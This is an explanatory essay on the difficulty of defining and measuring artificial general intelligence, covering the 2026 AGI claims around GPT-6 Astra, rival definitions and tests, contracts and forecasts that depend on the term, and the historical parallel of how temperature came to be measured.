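# Measuring General Intelligence in AI: Definitions, Metrics and Methods

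## What do "general intelligence", "definition" and "measurement" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of thing. Several large companies say they are trying to build AGI, and some government policies mention it. Researchers have proposed many tests for it but have never agreed on exactly what it is. This disagreement matters more now that some of the people building AI systems say AGI is here.

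On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The claim was vague, since Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, was more direct. "AGI has arrived", Huang wrote a few days later, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*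 (2026). Huang had already said much the same to a podcaster in March, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, a research body with its own conference and journal, looked for Astra's result on each of the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The list also includes Atari games, crash statistics from driverless cars, and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take eight passes as strong evidence of generality. The society found that none of these tests is generally accepted.

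Nobody had a score for Astra on some of these tests. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society sorted its evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it could find no comparable test. This distinguishes untested abilities from failed tests and avoids crediting one system with another's achievements. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified it.

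The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. Analysts at the research firm Forrester concluded that Astra is an early form of "competent" AGI, based on its learning, collaboration and tool-building, though they conceded that the learning lasts for only one session and the collaboration is still unreliable. The two groups could disagree without either getting a fact wrong, because they applied different standards to the same model.

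### Where the term came from

*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 虎嗅网, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 in an article about automated arms production and the risks of new technology. Hardly anyone noticed for eight years, and the people who made the term popular had never heard of Gubrud. In 2001 they were planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence, and they needed a title other than "artificial intelligence" because people were by then using that term for spam filters. They tried "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list, and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out his earlier use in an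 online discussion, and the others checked and confirmed it.

Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, remembers a time when anyone who talked about building thinking machines sounded like a crank. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the term "AGI" as a rallying label for that small, stubborn community. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, connects the term to some researchers' frustration with projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They thought the field was succeeding at single tasks and forgetting its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's work. Both accounts appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

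AGI began as the name of an ambition, which didn't need a defined endpoint. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The meaning changed when people began to define one. Mitchell recounts that as robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks, and the term came to mean roughly what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

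People also began to confuse breadth with level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates the two by describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) as general even though they were barely articulate. On that reading, AGI arrived years ago. He made this argument in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig.

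Three definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are in wide use today. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI*, a paper from October 2025, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes tests built on unfamiliar puzzles and games, describes AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

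A system could satisfy OpenAI's Charter and fail ARC Prize's definition. For example, it might have absorbed most of the internet and be able to do most paid work, but need a thousand examples to pick up a card game that a child learns in ten minutes. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, makes a similar complaint about today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

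### Fever, temperature and 38 °C

Much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived comes from confusing four different things, and a fever is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

A definition by necessary and sufficient conditions lists conditions that every case of a thing meets and nothing else does. For example, a doctor might define fever as a rise in body temperature that happens because the brain has raised its target temperature. Heatstroke does not qualify because the brain's target stays the same, even though the body gets just as hot.

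A working definition is looser. It is good enough to use for now, and the people using it expect to revise it. For example, "running hot because you're ill" is an adequate definition of fever for most parents.

A metric is the rule that turns test results into a number, in this case body temperature in degrees Celsius. Temperature is different from fever, because everybody has a temperature all the time and a nurse can record it without using the word "fever".

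A threshold is a cutoff that people choose on the metric. Doctors usually set the threshold for fever at 38 °C, though some use 38.3 °C, and nothing special happens in the body at either temperature. A marathon runner with heatstroke can reach 40 °C without having a fever, while a frail patient with pneumonia can have one at 37.6 °C. Doctors know about these exceptions but keep the threshold because it is useful.

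People who talk about AGI usually have some of these but not others. OpenAI's Charter has the form of a definition but includes no metric. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that it also contains a value judgement, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to the Charter's wording, but OpenAI published no GDPval score at the Astra launch. TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out the omission but grants that a missing score does not disprove anything.

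By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft counted a system as AGI if it could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports recounted by TechTrenches. That is a metric and a threshold as precise as 38 °C, and an accountant could check it. But profit also depends on prices and competitors, so it is a strange measure of intelligence. In April 2026 the two companies rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress.

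In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that runs from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" up to "superhuman" AGI. The scale sets thresholds but gives no way to measure whether a system meets them. As Scientific American points out, it doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many would make a system general. *A Definition of AGI* is more complete. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, adapts tests that psychologists use on people, and produces a percentage score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. ARC Prize has a definition and a metric but deliberately sets no threshold for AGI. When it launched its latest test, it said that even the top score would not be proof of AGI.

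Turing's Imitation Game is the classic working definition of intelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recounts approvingly that Turing thought "intelligent" was too ill-defined to work with, so he proposed to call a machine intelligent if a person could not tell it from another human in conversation. This is an operational definition, one that defines a thing by the procedure for testing it. The interviewer assumed that AI had passed Turing's test long ago, and the two went on to discuss what AGI is.

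### What stands behind a score

People who study testing use "construct" for a property that a test aims to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In a fever, for example, the construct is the brain's raised temperature target, which a doctor can only infer. Reasoning ability and general intelligence are also constructs. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, though some, such as Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, deny that it exists.

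The test procedure is everything the tester specifies about how the test runs. For a thermometer, that includes whether it goes under the tongue or in the armpit, how long it stays there, and how long to wait after a hot drink. For an AI system, it covers the tasks, the instructions, the tools, the memory, the effort allowed, the scoring and the people who serve as the comparison. OpenAI has at times described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools and memory, all of which a test procedure would specify.

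A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can take the same test. OSWorld 2.0, for example, measures how well a model can operate a computer. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%.

A harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its reasoning between requests.

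Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same answer. Two readings from a good thermometer, taken a minute apart, should match. Published AI scores can be less consistent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that after the launch OpenAI changed Astra's stated hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the live site. ARC Prize lists both figures for the same harness at two different effort settings, so that change may reflect a different procedure rather than an unreliable test, but the changes to the hallucination rate are harder to explain.

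People in AI also use "reliability" to mean how often a system succeeds, whereas in measurement it is a property of the test. For example, according to figures in 虎嗅网, the length of time Astra can work independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something else. It is separate from reliability, so a score can be reliable without being valid. Ten thermometers might all correctly read 40 °C for the overheated marathon runner, even though the runner has no fever.

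In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who have the skills on the test tend to have many others, but there was no reason to expect that of the program. Mitchell similarly worries that a chatbot that does well on the bar exam may not be able to do the things that a person with the same score could do.

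A nurse can track a patient's temperature without a view on what the brain is doing or whether 38 °C is the right threshold for fever. It is less clear that anyone can track progress toward AGI this way, because people also dispute the tests used to measure it. Johnson holds that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition or construct, while DeepMind's researchers preferred to start from what systems can demonstrably do. Which has to come first in tracking progress toward AGI: a full definition, a working definition, a metric, or a test procedure people can trust?

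## Does AGI need a definition before progress toward it can be tracked?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI is already here. The four, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, started from what they called a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They did not try to turn this into a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and they judged that large language models can already do enough to meet it. Several critics think their mistake lies in how they defined general intelligence, before they considered the evidence.

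### The case for defining first

One of those critics is Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that we must say what intelligence is before we can work out how to detect it. Suppose a miner defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that something yellow and metallic is gold. It could be pyrite, and the definition gives him no way to tell. Feser thinks the *Nature* definition has the same fault. It counts calculators and chess programs as intelligent in a narrow way, when many critics of AI say that such machines only mimic intelligence.

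Feser also finds the definition circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that takes intelligence. In his view, mathematics, language and science follow from intelligence, just as being clear and liquid follows from being H2O. Heavy water is also clear and liquid but has a different makeup. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to the next.

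Feser's argument is good on whether machines really think, since a perfect mimic would get the same test scores as a real thinker and you couldn't tell them apart by scores alone. It is much weaker on tracking progress, because Feser's definition doesn't lead to a test either. Feser concludes that AI has no intelligence by looking at how computers work, just as we know that Penn and Teller do no real magic because their methods are sleight of hand. A commenter asked whether there is any specific thing that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. Unless there is one that somebody could test for, the difference between real and simulated intelligence will never show up in a measurement, and people tracking AI's abilities can ignore it.

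The gold example also counts against Feser's argument. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone understood atoms, because gold is nearly four times as dense and flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters. The miners had to know that a yellow color wasn't enough to identify gold, which is much less than knowing gold's essence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a non-metaphysical case for defining AGI. It sorts published definitions of AGI by what each counts as achieving it. It then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess, under each definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

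| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid workers | OpenAI's Charter | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Place on a scale | DeepMind's levels | No, only "emerging" AGI |
| Profile on psychological tests | *A Definition of AGI* | No, long-term memory is too weak |
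| Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC Prize's puzzles | No, the best competition entry got 24% |
| Nothing, because no threshold makes sense | Critics of the whole idea | No verdict |

The first and fourth rows can both compare AI with a well-educated adult and still give opposite answers, because one requires only beating that adult at many tasks, while the other requires matching the adult across the whole range of abilities. Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about what AI can do won't settle the dispute by itself, because people are measuring different quantities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a related problem with the phrase "human-level", since people vary enormously and nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and help the human and the AI each get.

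The 24% is a 2025 result. With one harness, Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC Prize's next test, so the answer in the fifth row is now less clearly no. Evidence can't show which definition is right, but if systems keep improving until the answer in every row is yes, hardly anyone will care about the differences between definitions.

Aguilera Briones also claims less than the paper's title suggests. The need to define first applies to declarations that AGI has arrived, and to the laws and contracts that depend on such declarations. People who want a shared vocabulary can put up with more vagueness, and forecasters can make do with anything that follows a measurable trend. And if the definitions really do pick out different quantities, the obvious response is to track each of them separately. (The sorting and the scoring are also one person's work, and Aguilera Briones says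 plainly that independent raters have yet to try them.)

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to supply the missing definition. Chen, who is at the University of Tokyo, borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar mess over the word "probability" in the middle of the last century. Carnap called the job explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. An explication is never simply right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and Carnap judged candidates on four things:

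- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one. "Time taken to run 100 metres" is an exact definition of intelligence, but it has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using it should be clear. Chen adds that the words should mean the same for people and for machines, which rules out "memory", since nobody can buy a person more of it.
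- **Fruitfulness.** It should help scientists to state general laws. Zoologists stopped counting whales and seals as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them.
- **Simplicity.** It should be no more complicated than it has to be.

Chen applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Prediction does well, but Chen thinks it fails to explain how predictions connect to behaviour and its benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

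Explication is the most reasonable version of the view that AGI must be defined first, but even it requires some measurement before the definition is settled. Chen admits that nobody can know whether a definition is fruitful until scientists have worked with it. Carnap also distinguished concepts that sort things, such as "AGI or not", from concepts that compare them, such as "more capable than", and tracking progress requires only the second kind.

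Carnap found that people who argued about probability were using one word for both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept could cover both. The term "AGI" could easily have a similar problem, since it can refer to a system that can already do most things or to one that can learn to do new things.

### Turing's substitute

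In 1950, Alan Turing avoided having to define thinking by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and that relying on the normal use of its words would amount to holding an opinion poll. In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. An interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

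Turing expected people to object that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks in a way quite unlike ours, and he accepted this. A win is good evidence that a machine can do something like thinking, but a loss shows little. The game therefore differs from a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, under which a machine that lost would not count as thinking. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

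Turing gave researchers a test they could run, and a machine eventually passed it. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. This didn't end the argument about AGI, which is unsurprising because a test on which people do worse than the machine can't measure how close the machine is to being a person.

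Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues follow Turing's approach but use a far wider range of evidence. Much of their commentary argues against conditions that other people consider necessary for AGI. They say AGI doesn't have to be perfect or know everything, because no person is or does. It doesn't have to work like a human brain. It doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. It doesn't need goals of its own, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. It can also learn slowly, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.

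That leaves them with clear cases (people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't) and with evidence, which they sort into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's game requires. The expert level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. They judged that language models had reached the first two levels. They grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary and no single test is decisive, but they say we manage to judge other people's intelligence under the same limits.

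Most of the authors' work in ruling out proposed conditions for general intelligence is useful, since a condition that some obviously intelligent person fails to meet can't be necessary. But Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found a real inconsistency. The authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet when critics bring up physical tasks that humans can do, they call requiring those tasks a bias toward humans. Will Conner, in the same thread, thinks the Oracle is too quick an answer to people who believe that a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes.

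The chess master example has a similar weakness. It works if intelligence means existing skill, but fails if intelligence means the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which is roughly ARC Prize's view. The argument therefore does depend on a definition, because it assumes that slow learning doesn't count against a system. The blog post *Turing cycles* gives the most moderate answer to the question. It treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

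Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised an old objection to behavioural tests of intelligence. A look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would have to be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is conceptual. Behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, so anyone judging a machine should use everything they know about it, including how it came about. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but can't rely on appearance after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes.

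Maudlin is right about this, but it doesn't follow that testers need a definition. The look-up tables that cause trouble in practice are small, and they form when a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Testers can guard against that by writing new questions, whatever they think intelligence is.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the *Nature* article changes the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since watered it down to high scores on benchmarks. They also warn against reading too much into behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't mean they could reason about people.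 In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about how reliable a news source was, but mostly stayed confident when thin evidence made the humans cautious.

These are good examples of better testing, but researchers didn't need to define intelligence first. They found the difference between the people and the models by looking more closely at what both did. The history is also less tidy than the three authors suggest, since "AGI" started out as a rallying label. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They played down AI's results in mathematics as quick recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open only because they were obscure, but OpenAI has since produced its proof on the well-known Navier–Stokes problem.

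### Clear from a distance

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested that a vague target might have worked for so long because it is perfectly clear from far away, and people begin to argue about where it is only as they approach. A driver setting out from Edinburgh for London doesn't need to know where London starts until somewhere around the ring road, when "London" could mean the built-up area, the 32 boroughs or the old City.

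Nobody needed an exact boundary for AGI when the best programs could play chess and do nothing else. By 2025, well-informed people disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 model was a kind of AGI, and in 2026 the AGI Society and Forrester disagreed about Astra. But people also argue because valuations, regulation and reputations depend on the answer, so the amount of disagreement doesn't measure how close AGI is.

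Irving's picture assumes that all the definitions lie in roughly the same direction. They did when machines were bad at nearly everything, since almost any improvement was progress on all of them. That assumption is less safe now, because a company could keep making its models better at paid work while their long-term memory stayed as poor as ever. This would be steady progress on some definitions and very little on others. Someone would have to track several measures to see this, but wouldn't have to decide which of them defines AGI.

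### Giving up on AGI

Some people would rather drop AGI as a target than define it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and it changed the world immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be neither unmistakable nor immediately transformative. Even a very capable system would take decades to spread through the economy, because businesses have to build products around it, retrain people and reorganise. They say that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, nobody would have reason to do anything differently.

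Narayanan and Kapoor see a flaw in every kind of definition. Under a definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, whether a system counts as AGI depends as much on the rest of the world as on the system. For example, no system can replace a medical researcher as long as we refuse to let it run experiments on patients. A definition based on human-like inner workings requires observing those workings, which nobody knows how to do. If the definition is based on test scores, companies will train for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only after its effects had appeared.

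This argument works better against the label "AGI" than against thresholds in general. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for AI that improves itself, and such systems require someone to measure something and decide when to raise the alarm. They are also wrong that an announcement of AGI could never matter, because for several years one would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

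In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the goal of AI research. They argue that because everyone uses the word, people assume they agree and never discuss their real disagreement about what is worth building. Calling a system "general" also lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. They identify eight things that researchers have meant by generality, from the variety of tasks to how much the performance surprises people. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones and give more kinds of people a say in choosing them.

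In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain why they don't expect people to agree on a definition of AGI. They argue that people use the word "intelligence", like "health", both to describe something and to express approval of it. For example, whether AGI has to be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen depends partly on how much one values physical work, which no experiment will settle.

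Their proposal still needs definitions, because anyone who replaces AGI with a dozen specific abilities has to define each one. One of their own complaints is that tests of "language understanding" may not measure understanding. Defining specific abilities should be easier, though, since "can translate a contract from Spanish" leaves much less room for argument than "is generally intelligent".

Goldfeder, Wyder, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues argue for a target other than AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They don't think human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a good program, and we fail to notice because the rest of us are worse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything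 computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper's response is that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill in useful skills that humans lack. Under this proposal, any definition must be consistent, describe a possible goal, and allow people to measure progress toward it. The proposed measure is how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

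It isn't clear that their own definition passes. They fault OpenAI's Charter because testing a system against it would take an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own phrase "anything important" also needs a list, and somebody has to decide what is important. Their table of failed definitions also includes the Charter's sentence twice, under OpenAI and under another source, with a different fault each time. The useful part is their measure, speed of adaptation, which researchers could adopt now without accepting the new name or giving up the old one.

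### Where somebody has to say yes or no

Most disagreements about how to define AGI can stay unsettled for years without doing any harm, but a contract that depends on AGI needs a way to decide whether it has been achieved. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI secured its rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the first decision about whether that had happened, even though it had the most to gain from saying yes. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration.

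On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition and the process remained the same. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and The Decoder reads it the same way. In July, Malik (2026) reported that the companies had revised the partnership again and that Microsoft was giving up exclusive access, but the April terms had already ended that exclusivity.

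Aguilera Briones notes that the companies haven't said publicly why they made the change or whether the panel still has a role. They replaced a disputed word with two dates, 2030 and 2032, so everyone will know when they arrive.

Forecasters also need a way to decide whether AGI has arrived, because someone eventually has to judge which forecasts were right. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a long-running question on when a "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. It must also do well on a set of common-sense language puzzles and the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

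These conditions are concrete, but they have become outdated. The organisers of the Loebner Prize stopped holding it after 2019. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, which made sense for a program built to sit the test but makes very little sense for a model that has read much of the internet. Precise criteria can also resolve a question without testing what people thought they were predicting. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise another Metaculus question, on when machines will match human intelligence, because the answer depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

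Forecasts of AGI also have no track record to speak of. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found no resolved forecasts that anyone could use to check how good the forecasters are. (Language models wrote the first draft of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

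Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since full automation requires businesses to use the machines, but respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job at about the same time. The respondents therefore seem to have given very different answers to nearly the same question.

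Even with a single definition, how the question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The direction in which forecasts move is much steadier. Compared with the previous year's survey, the median forecast had moved 13 years earlier for doing every task and 48 years earlier for full automation. Metaculus forecasts had also fallen, from about 50 years away to about five. Irving's argument would lead us to expect this pattern, in which forecasters can agree that AGI is getting closer even when their dates for it are decades apart.

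### Tests with a pass mark

Some people have tried to use a test to decide what counts as AGI, rather than argue about wording. DeepMind's Shane Legg now talks about "minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. In Legg's test, the system first attempts a broad set of tasks on which testers know how ordinary people perform, and one clear failure rules it out. If it passes, a team of people gets perhaps a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task that it can't do, using any method they like, including looking inside the system. If they find none, Legg would call it AGI for practical purposes.

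The second stage makes the test harder to prepare for than a fixed list, and it lets sceptics look for failures instead of only objecting. But somebody still has to decide whether a task that the team finds is "cognitive" and whether people can "typically" do it. The value of a pass also depends on how thorough the search was. A dozen people looking for six weeks might miss a weakness that a million users would find in an afternoon.

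In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), who co-founded the Google Brain research team, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which resembles a job trial. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a browser, internet access and video-call software. A judge designs a multi-day experience, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

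The judge's plans stay secret until the test begins, so nobody can tune a model to them. Ng wanted to avoid the faults of both fixed benchmarks and Turing's original game. When the organisers of the Loebner Prize ran that game, imitating human typing errors helped to fool the judges. Ng's test rewards useful work instead. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system has to pass. An excellent call-centre operator isn't a general intelligence, and a judge who picked bookkeeping might get a different result from one who picked event planning. Ng wouldn't mind if every system failed, since that would reduce some of the hype.

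Gary Marcus drew up the ten tasks with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them. Some are things many people can do, such as watching a new film and following the plot. Others are specialist work, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turning mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra did something very similar to the last of these with the Navier–Stokes proof, although the bet requires it for arbitrary proofs. The hardest are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

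Marcus and Brundage need a panel of judges to decide whether a screenplay is good enough, so their threshold of eight tasks out of ten is less precise than it looks. It also differs greatly from Legg's. Most adults would pass Legg's test but couldn't do eight of the ten tasks, while an AI might do eight and still fail Legg's test on something that any adult can do.

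## How have other sciences measured things they could not yet define?

People measured temperature for about 250 years before anyone had a satisfactory definition of it. Around 1600, the Italian doctor Sanctorius marked a scale on a glass tube, using snow for one end and a candle flame for the other. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) arrived at a definition that physicists could keep in 1854. Thermometers improved enormously in the meantime. If AI testers can do the same, they don't have to settle what AGI is before they measure anything.

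### From skin to steam

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, recounts the history of temperature in a 2004 book. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, that history begins with touch, which can distinguish warm from cold but is sometimes wrong. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

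The next step was the thermoscope, a tube in which fluid rises as it gets warmer. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. People trusted it at first because its readings mostly matched what they felt, and later trusted it over their sense of touch in cases like the lukewarm bowl. Chang thinks this is normal. A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to replace it, but not every time.

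To put numbers on the tube, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman had his own standards, which matched nobody else's. People proposed melting butter, the greatest heat of summer, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. By the middle of the 18th century there were around 30 temperature scales, according to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*. A presentation from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, shows a thermometer from 1754, now in a Utrecht museum, with 18 scales on it.

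Even boiling water was a poor fixed point for thermometers. When the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit, according to a University of Cambridge history. Air pressure caused part of the difference, and the committee could standardise it. But Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, had also found that water boils at a much higher temperature without its dissolved air. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and at more than 101 °C in a glass one.

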